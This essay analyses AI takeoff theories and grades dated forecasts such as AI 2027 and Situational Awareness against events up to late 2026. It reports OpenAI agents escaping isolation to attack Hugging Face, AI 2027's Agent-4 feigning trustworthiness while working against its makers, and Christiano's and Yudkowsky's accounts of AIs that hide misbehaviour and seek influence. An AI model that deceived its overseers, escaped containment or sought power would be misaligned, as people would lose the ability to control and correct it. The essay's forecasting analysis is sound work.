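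Whether such a loop explodes depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to design the next, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never passes 24 months however many generations follow. If instead each generation is twice as good at research but faces a problem twice as hard, every step takes 12 months, and ten steps take ten years. Good's argument explains why a loop could form, but not which case applies.

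Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this is only mild evidence against his judgement, since "more probable than not" could mean a probability of 51 percent. Vinge's forecast could still prove correct. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) takes his phrase "within thirty years" as a prediction for 2023, but the range he stated runs to the end of 2030. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and growth in computing power has been essential to AI's progress.

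Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, later quoted by the writer James Barrat, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He also thought that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

By late 2026 there was some evidence of a feedback loop. If AI tools caused the doubling of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic, that would be a modest version of what Good described. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and a single estimate can't show that.

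### Fast and slow takeoff

Bostrom gave Good's idea a timescale. AI Impacts sets out the three categories in *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, once it began, would probably be explosive. His reasoning uses a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

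Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort, so the rate of improvement keeps rising unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom compared people's position after such a change with that of chimpanzees, who can't negotiate with humans.

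Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, expected a more gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. He proposed a test, also quoted by AI Impacts, that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it doubles within any single year.

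The world economy would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years. It has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which would double it in about 23 years. Output is also an imperfect measure of danger, because AI could slip out of human control before it had much effect on economic statistics.

Many readers take "slow" takeoff to mean a long wait, but Christiano meant a smooth rise that might take only a few years, according to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes speed from continuity, meaning the absence of sudden jumps. Tom Davidson's model, produced for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a takeoff that is both fast and continuous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts about three years between AI that can do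 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky disputed the argument that only slightly worse versions would come before a powerful AI. He argued that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but those prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees, as he put it, have most of a human's brain technology, but they haven't come close to reaching the Moon. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would behave well to avoid getting caught, whereas one that could hide everything could misbehave. He concluded that a technology can improve smoothly while its effects arrive all at once, and he expected economic growth to stay on trend until AI suddenly killed everyone.

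That makes the theories hard to tell apart in advance. The world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano can reply that the rapid growth hasn't begun yet.

In other ways, the years since 2022 look more like Christiano's picture. Most new frontier models have been better versions of products already on sale, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres before anyone has built an AI that could take over the world. Christiano complained in 2018 that believers in fast takeoff imagined a world much like their own, except that somebody was about to gain an overwhelming lead, but the world of 2026 has already changed too much to fit that description.

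Defenders of fast takeoff can answer that the period Bostrom describes begins only when AI reaches human level. OpenAI told journalists in early September 2026 that its Astra model was AGI. If Astra is human-level in Bostrom's sense, three months have passed without the takeoff of minutes to days. Most expert forecasts favour the view that Astra hasn't reached that level, so the fast-takeoff claim in *Superintelligence* is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

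Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. The clearest public test of his disagreement with Yudkowsky went slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. In 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

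Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability the other forecaster had, so it should shift the odds between their views by a factor of two or more. That is a small shift, and the result is mainly evidence about how fast AI would learn mathematics. It is only weak evidence about what happens after AI reaches human level.

### Who would build it, and how openly?

The speed of takeoff affects how much a lead matters. Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

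DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. If the leading developer had the same lead when takeoff began, it would finish a two-day takeoff long before its rival started, but would be only a ninth of the way through a three-year takeoff when its rival began. The close competition of 2026 therefore makes a decisive lead less likely if takeoff lasts several years, but does almost nothing to prevent one if takeoff lasts days.

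Several of these writers thought the public might see very little before advanced AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant probability that few signs of AGI would be visible outside a secret project, as with the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting some settings.

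Developers have been far more open than in the scenarios where AI is built in secret. More than a billion people use AI products, and several companies in the United States and China sell models of similar ability. The theorists who described secret projects gave too little weight to the cost of frontier AI. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips has to show customers and investors what its models can do, whereas the US government funded the Manhattan Project.

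Secrecy could still return. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and in September 2026 it shelved an updated Astra that its staff had already tested. If AI takes over most research, a developer may gain more by using its best system privately than by selling it. Christiano (2019) allowed for this in *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to be widely used across the economy, but thought that in a fast enough takeoff the problems he described would occur inside a single laboratory.

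### Would anyone notice in time?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues that people might see plenty of warning signs and still not feel able to act. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

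In Yudkowsky's interpretation, people were more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but no clear signal that would make people agree it was near. Even the people closest to an invention can badly misjudge whether or when it will work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Sceptics can also dismiss any impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion.

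The computer scientist Oren Etzioni took the opposite view, that certain achievements would give warning like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that there might not be ample time between those achievements and AGI. People would also have to agree on which achievements count. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that researchers once proposed chess, Go and the creation of art as signs that AGI was close, but machines managed all three without any general agreement that it was. The page gives the mathematics gold medal as an example of a possible alarm, but the 2025 result didn't produce agreement either.

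The essay also contains more specific expectations about the period before AGI, and they have fared unevenly.

| Yudkowsky's expectation in 2017 | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sign of AGI that everyone accepts | Held: some researchers think AGI exists, while the median expert on one panel says 2050 |
| The average researcher still sees AGI as distant | Largely held: in December 2024, researchers' 50 percent date for all tasks was 2042 |
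| Heads of major research groups dismiss the fear of extinction | Mostly failed: the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a warning in 2023 |
| Critics call that fear a distraction from problems such as biased loan decisions | Held: a *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint in 2023 |
| Any general panic starts with something like a film and concerns minor dangers | Mostly failed: AI agents had attacked a real company, and people feared extinction |

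Yudkowsky applied some of these expectations to the last months or years before AGI, so the verdicts could change.

The alarm of September 2026 seems to contradict Yudkowsky's main thesis, but his defenders can claim that it supports his thesis. He had predicted that people would lack shared knowledge of how near AGI was and what should be done about it. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but experts' dates for AGI differed by decades, the president called the warnings a hoax, and legislators couldn't agree on what a law should contain.

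Jacob Coxon's resignation post worked like a fire alarm in one respect, which is that it made concern respectable among executives and members of Congress, even though it was much weaker evidence of danger than the attack on Hugging Face.

A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have rehearsed since childhood, and that this training may matter more than a clear signal. Congress had no such practised response in September 2026, since the leading Senate proposal didn't even have a published text.

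A thesis explains very little if both calm and panic would confirm it. Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by saying what would prove him wrong. He would be wrong if a sign appeared before AGI that everyone knew about and agreed on, and that let people act without worrying that it was too early. No such sign has appeared, but people have needed such agreement less than his essay implies. Developers paused training and voters restricted data centres while they still disagreed about when AGI would come.

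### Would notice lead to action?

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided this question into parts that are easier to check. He set out a hopeful argument, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman: visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, leaders who see them will probably take safety measures, and those measures will work. Among his reasons for hope were that leaders had acted against the risk of asteroids and that selfish people have a stronger reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prevent climate change.

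Muehlhauser thought that there was more than a 10 percent chance of no visible signals, that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered the question with "probably not".

Events have clearly confirmed only the first step, the appearance of visible signals, and this should reassure us very little. Suppose the chance of visible signals was 90 percent, about the highest figure consistent with Muehlhauser's doubt. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the chance of leaders taking measures was 80 percent and the chance of those measures being enough was 50 percent. The chance that all goes well is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent. Once the signals have appeared, the 0.9 becomes 1, and the result rises only to 40 percent.

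Leaders have taken some measures, such as the laws in California and the European Union, but Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. One of Muehlhauser's reasons for hope was that leaders could identify the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel Prizes. Geoffrey Hinton won one in 2024, more than a year after he signed the extinction statement, and Congress still didn't act on his warnings.

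Christiano's 2019 essay describes how a society might notice the problem and still lose control. In his scenario, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. A police force that uses it to reduce complaints does so at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing the complaints. Legislation is designed to look as if it solves problems. Reformers then need AI's help to understand what has gone wrong, but their AI also pursues measurable goals. Christiano expected "significant populist pushes for reform" that would mostly be badly directed, and thought that any country that really slowed down would fall behind.

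The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. Christiano thought people might not respond until they saw a clear "warning shot", and that stopping small failures might prevent any medium-sized warning. Eventually many systems could fail together, when it was too late to recover. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people couldn't simply reverse course after delegating most work to AI, because by then almost everything in the world would be done by AIs that didn't want the change reversed.

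The attack on Hugging Face could reasonably count as a warning shot, and the reaction partly fits Christiano's account. The attack led to weeks-long pauses, investigations and a voluntary accord, while many of the voters who restricted data centres were worried about electricity bills. But a critic can call almost any reform badly directed, and restricting data centres may slow AI whatever the voters' motives. The most serious part of Christiano's scenario hasn't happened. People still run police forces and legislatures, and OpenAI could stop its agents once it had identified them.

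Yudkowsky gave a more general reason for pessimism, the "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution that ignores an obvious danger is usually too incompetent to respond well to the next shock. In the 2021 exchange he used Covid as an example. Governments were alarmed, but politicians never seriously discussed many of the measures he thought necessary. Congress's record on AI fits the law well, but the European Union's fits it less well because the EU had written enforceable rules for powerful models two years before the alarm.

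Vinge went further and claimed that progress towards superhuman AI would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Events haven't tested this, since most governments in 2026 are still trying to attract AI companies. The competitive pressure he described is real, and Anthropic cited it when it weakened its promise to pause. But Vinge was writing before frontier AI came to depend on huge data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Governments can find and restrict these much more easily than a program on an ordinary computer, provided the main AI powers agree to.

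## How have the dated scenarios fared?

Few of the older scenarios gave dates for anything short of superhuman AI. Since 2021, several writers have described the years up to 2027 in enough detail for readers to check each claim. These newer scenarios have predicted technology and revenue well, but politics less well. Their best-known political forecast, an insider's warning followed by a public backlash, came true about a year early, but without the government control that followed in the scenario.

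A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent claims and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Grading the claims separately is therefore fairer. In the tables below, "early" means an event came before the scenario's date, and "late" means it came after that date or is overdue.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

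*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026.

| Subject | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 2025, developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Mostly right | Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though some models also got bigger |
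| Capability | AI matches experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | Early | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Capability | AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | Right | Programmers now use AI agents widely |
| Spending | From 2023, revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
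| Spending | The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong | New factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| Public reaction | Hype fades in 2024 and returns in 2026 | Wrong | Legislatures discussed AI more in 2024 than in 2023, and spending on data centres surged |
| Public reaction | AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet into rival political territories | Wrong | Most people still share the same large platforms |
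| Government | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls in 2024 | Early | The United States restricted exports in late 2022 |

Kokotajlo reviewed most of these results in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong, though he wasn't sure whether covert influence is rare or just well hidden. One reason he gave was that technology companies stopped openly favouring the left, so conservatives had less need to build their own internet. He was right about assistants, but partly for the wrong reason. He had expected developers to train language models on games, whereas they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

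His mistake about hype is the most relevant to attention. He expected interest to fall once AI disappointed people, much as in Downs's issue-attention cycle, but new models kept it high.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the essay, then listed some exceptions. Alexander was promoting a new scenario that he and Kokotajlo had written together, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Collier, who had no such stake, also called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". However, people remember this essay because it did well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop that encouraged others to write scenarios too, and a fair test of the method would include all of them.

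### Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). In his summary of it on For Our Posterity, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He assumed that the computing power used for training would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better methods would contribute the same again, for a combined factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a clever high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

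| Subject | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AGI by 2027 | Undecided | OpenAI says it has AGI, but most experts disagree |
| Capability | AI masters GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within one or two model generations | Right | One model scored 94.3 percent by May 2026 |
| Capability | Models that anyone can download fall far behind | Wrong | DeepSeek and others have stayed close to the leaders |
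| Spending | One company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Late | The best figure in March 2026 was about $60 billion |
| Spending | Electricity becomes the main limit on growth | Right | Waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years |
| Government | Key AGI secrets leak to China by mid-2026 | Undecided | A successful theft might never become public |
| Government | The government merges the laboratories into one national project in 2027 or 2028 | Undecided | So far there is only a voluntary accord |

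The reviewers disagree about Aschenbrenner's overall record. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight political and economic ones as false. *Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026) rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong (on downloadable models), two as open and two as too early to grade. Each reviewer chose which claims to count, so the totals aren't comparable. Edison disclosed that AI had probably generated more than 30 percent of the post. The revenue verdict comes from *How did Leopold do* (2026), for which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis. Its human author thought a miss by less than a factor of two wasn't that bad.

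Dubach suggests that a vivid, dated story works well for things that follow smooth trends, such as computing power, and badly for elections and political coalitions. The evidence on technology fits this. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner called electricity the main constraint about six months before industry analysts published their headline figures. But his prediction of a national project can't have failed yet, because it isn't due until 2027 or 2028, according to the list of predictions kept by Stock Alarm (2026), an investment blog.

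### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. That AI speeds up research, and by October the company and the government must decide whether to keep using a newer model that may be working against its makers. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which superintelligence arrives in December, and a "slowdown" ending. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

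A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that the year in the title was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, the story will have been wrong, but some of its contributors' forecasts will not have been.

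| Subject | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025 | Right | Early agents that used a computer struggled to attract users |
| Capability | AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | Late | The best score was 74.5 percent then and 81 percent by the end of the year |
| Capability | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Wrong | The authors put the lead among American companies at 0–2 months |
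| Capability | A superhuman coder exists by March 2027 | Undecided | The date hasn't arrived |
| Spending | The leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Early | Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, a source told Reuters |
| Public reaction | An insider's warning causes a backlash in October 2027 | Early | Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 |
| Government | China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | Late | The authors had seen no sign of it by August |
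| Government | American officials join the leading company's management in October 2027 | Undecided | The date hasn't arrived |

### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with events. Kokotajlo founded the project, so the forecasters were grading their own predictions. They summarised the numerical predictions as a "pace", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

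The scenario predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure by October, six months after publication, so by this measure its progress was about a third as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Counting all 15 equally gave a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, where reality was mostly on schedule. The forecasters sensibly preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted no more than, say, revenue. This lowered their own scenario's score to 58–66 percent, which they rounded to "roughly 65%".

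Whether AI progress appears to have kept pace with a forecast can depend on which curve is used for comparison. The length of programming task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, rose at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the forecasting model actually produced, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

The starting estimate of uplift, which is how much AI speeds up research, also matters. Suppose the forecasters believed in early 2025 that uplift was 20 percent and would reach 40 percent by the end of the year, but later learned that it had gone from zero to 20 percent. Uplift would have risen by as many points as they predicted, but only to the level where they thought it had started.

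These numbers are invented, but something similar happened. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. Uplift scored only 17 percent, mostly for this reason, according to a grader's comment on Second Thoughts.

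### From a pace to a date

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated the overall pace to 70–90 percent and used 75 percent as its main figure. To turn a pace into a date, it divides the time the scenario allowed by the pace:

date = start + (scenario's date − start) ÷ pace

The calculation runs from April 2025 (2025.25) to the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder, and the calculation places it at the beginning of 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years after the start. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the date is 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58, or about August 2027. The table applies the same formula to other figures.

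| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case | March 2028 |
| 65% | Grading of 2025, averaged by category | December 2027 |
| 75% | Main figure of August 2026 | August 2027 |
| 84% | Grading of 2025, median of single predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the range in August 2026 | March 2027 |

The formula assumes that AI progress will continue at its average pace since April 2025. If the pace was 65 percent in 2025 and averaged 75 percent by August 2026, it must have been about 88 percent in 2026. If that faster pace continues, the formula gives June 2027 instead of August 2027.

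But that apparent speed-up may not be real, because between the two gradings the authors dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 programming scores, which had been among their worst misses. The assumption of a constant pace is also doubtful, since in February they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, rather than from late 2027 to mid-2029 as under the simple formula.

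Kokotajlo moved his forecast by only one month in response to the 75 percent figure. He relied more on other methods, one of which extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. He estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to get from 1 to 19. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. A reader objected that no speed-up shows that AI can program without people, since a programmer who works 20 times faster is still necessary.

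Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods gave similar dates "independently". But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### What outsiders found

Full independent gradings of *AI 2027* are hard to find, but other forecasts offer a comparison. In a survey, forecasters predicted that AI would score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. That was too high, as was the prediction in *AI 2027*, but the forecasters also underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, but argued that the overshoot gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views.

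Dated forecasts about AI often fail even over a single year. Of the 69 annual forecasts of its own that State of AI Report's *Predictions* has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. By that standard, *AI 2027* has a good record up to late 2026. *AI 2027* described its forecast to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extended existing trends.

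### The rival picture

The best-known alternative is "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build AI.

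Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates, so their view is harder to grade. Their claim about slow economic change is right so far, since the world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate. But *AI 2027* doesn't predict dramatic economic effects before 2027 either, so ordinary growth doesn't yet favor one view over the other. The claim about control is undecided. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, which suggests that ordinary precautions can fail. But OpenAI then found and stopped them, as it might have done with any other serious security failure. Narayanan and Kapoor made no forecast about spending as specific as those in *AI 2027*. Their views on government are mainly recommendations, so events can't prove them right or wrong.

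The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would happen, beyond fears driven by hype, and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks wrong after the attack on Hugging Face. The second is in doubt, given METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled.

### An insider's warning, a year early

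In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain declares in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI. By then 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove. In September its safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee that puts officials alongside the company's managers.

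The first part of this sequence resembles the events of September 2026, when OpenAI told journalists that its Astra model was AGI, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued his warning within days. The opposition party took up the issue, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI, and companies and officials argued that America had to stay ahead of China. The technology industry in the scenario also answers the backlash by pointing to the arms race.

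In the scenario, OpenBrain's whistleblower reveals a secret model and evidence that it is deceiving its makers. Coxon revealed almost nothing new, because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR had already described the summer's incidents in public. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and left evidence behind, while the scenario's Agent-4 never tries to break out because it can gain more by appearing trustworthy and designing its successor. This difference is somewhat reassuring, because people can respond to a clumsy attack more easily than to careful sabotage.

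Governments responded much more weakly than in the story. The fictional White House has spent months worrying about its intelligence briefings and considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. In reality, Trump called the warnings a hoax and then signed a voluntary accord about audits. European leaders in the story hold summits to demand a pause, whereas the actual European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information under an existing law.

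The scenario also misjudged what would make AI unpopular in America. In it, the public mainly worries about jobs, and the example of opposition in late 2026 is a 10,000-person protest in Washington. In reality, electricity bills and data centres mattered a great deal, and voters passed more than 40 local restrictions.

The insider's warning came 13 months earlier than in the scenario, and even earlier relative to AI capability. When the memo leaks in the scenario, AI already does nearly all of OpenBrain's research, and in the "race" ending superintelligence is two months away. In 2026, people still directed research at the leading companies. If the authors' forecasts for automated coding are roughly right, politicians received the warning at least several months before that milestone, and much longer before superintelligence.

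Shortly before the alarm, the authors had called public salience their "biggest predictive error", because the survey they used to track it had shown no progress. They wondered if they had chosen the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader said he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly met people who already cared about AI. He thought the public had largely ignored or dismissed the Hugging Face attack. One of the authors agreed that a survey chosen in advance deserves more trust than an impression, but pointed to the growing number of members of Congress talking about catastrophic risks. Within weeks, Coxon's post had made AI a national issue. The scenario's 20 percent may still have been wrong, because a question about the country's single most important problem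 produces much lower figures than the 2026 election polls.

### Did the publicity change the outcome?

Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo discussed it with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Vice-President JD Vance later told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

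Critics complain that readers like Vance take AI 2027 as a warning about losing to China. The plot lends itself to that reading, since Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and DeepCent is only two months behind when the crucial decision comes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they have a close and hated rival. AI 2027 says it isn't a recommendation, and it favors the "slowdown" choice over the "race" choice. AI wipes out humanity in the "race" ending, which readers overlook if they take the scenario as a reason to race faster.

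*Situational Awareness* differs in that Aschenbrenner openly wanted the United States to win. He called superintelligence the country's most important national defence project and said that leaking secrets to China would be US security officials' greatest regret of the decade, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He was also an investor, which doesn't make him wrong but gave him a financial reason to want others to expect rapid growth.

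The order of events counts against the idea that *AI 2027* caused the American government to race. Trump made dominance in AI the official aim in January 2025, and Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation in February, both before the scenario came out in April. *Situational Awareness* came out early enough to have influenced them, but companies, investors and the Republican platform were already pushing in the same direction. Vance's answer to Douthat shows that *AI 2027* didn't stop him from worrying about China, but not that it made him worry.

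There is also little evidence that the scenarios have helped anyone avoid a race. One plausible benefit is practice, since an official who has played through a crisis in a tabletop exercise may recognise a real one sooner. But the company pauses of 2026 followed actual incidents, and the government Vance belongs to later opposed binding state laws on AI safety. On this evidence, *AI 2027* probably made the danger easier for officials to imagine without changing what they wanted to do about China.

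If publicity does slow AI down, the authors' dates will become harder to check. Since August 2026, they have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. One of them also suggested leaving public awareness out of assessments of the pace, because it doesn't affect how fast capabilities advance. That is reasonable for predicting what engineers could do. But if alarm leads to a law that delays automated coding until 2030, the authors could still say it would have arrived in 2027 or 2028 without the law, and nobody could prove them wrong.
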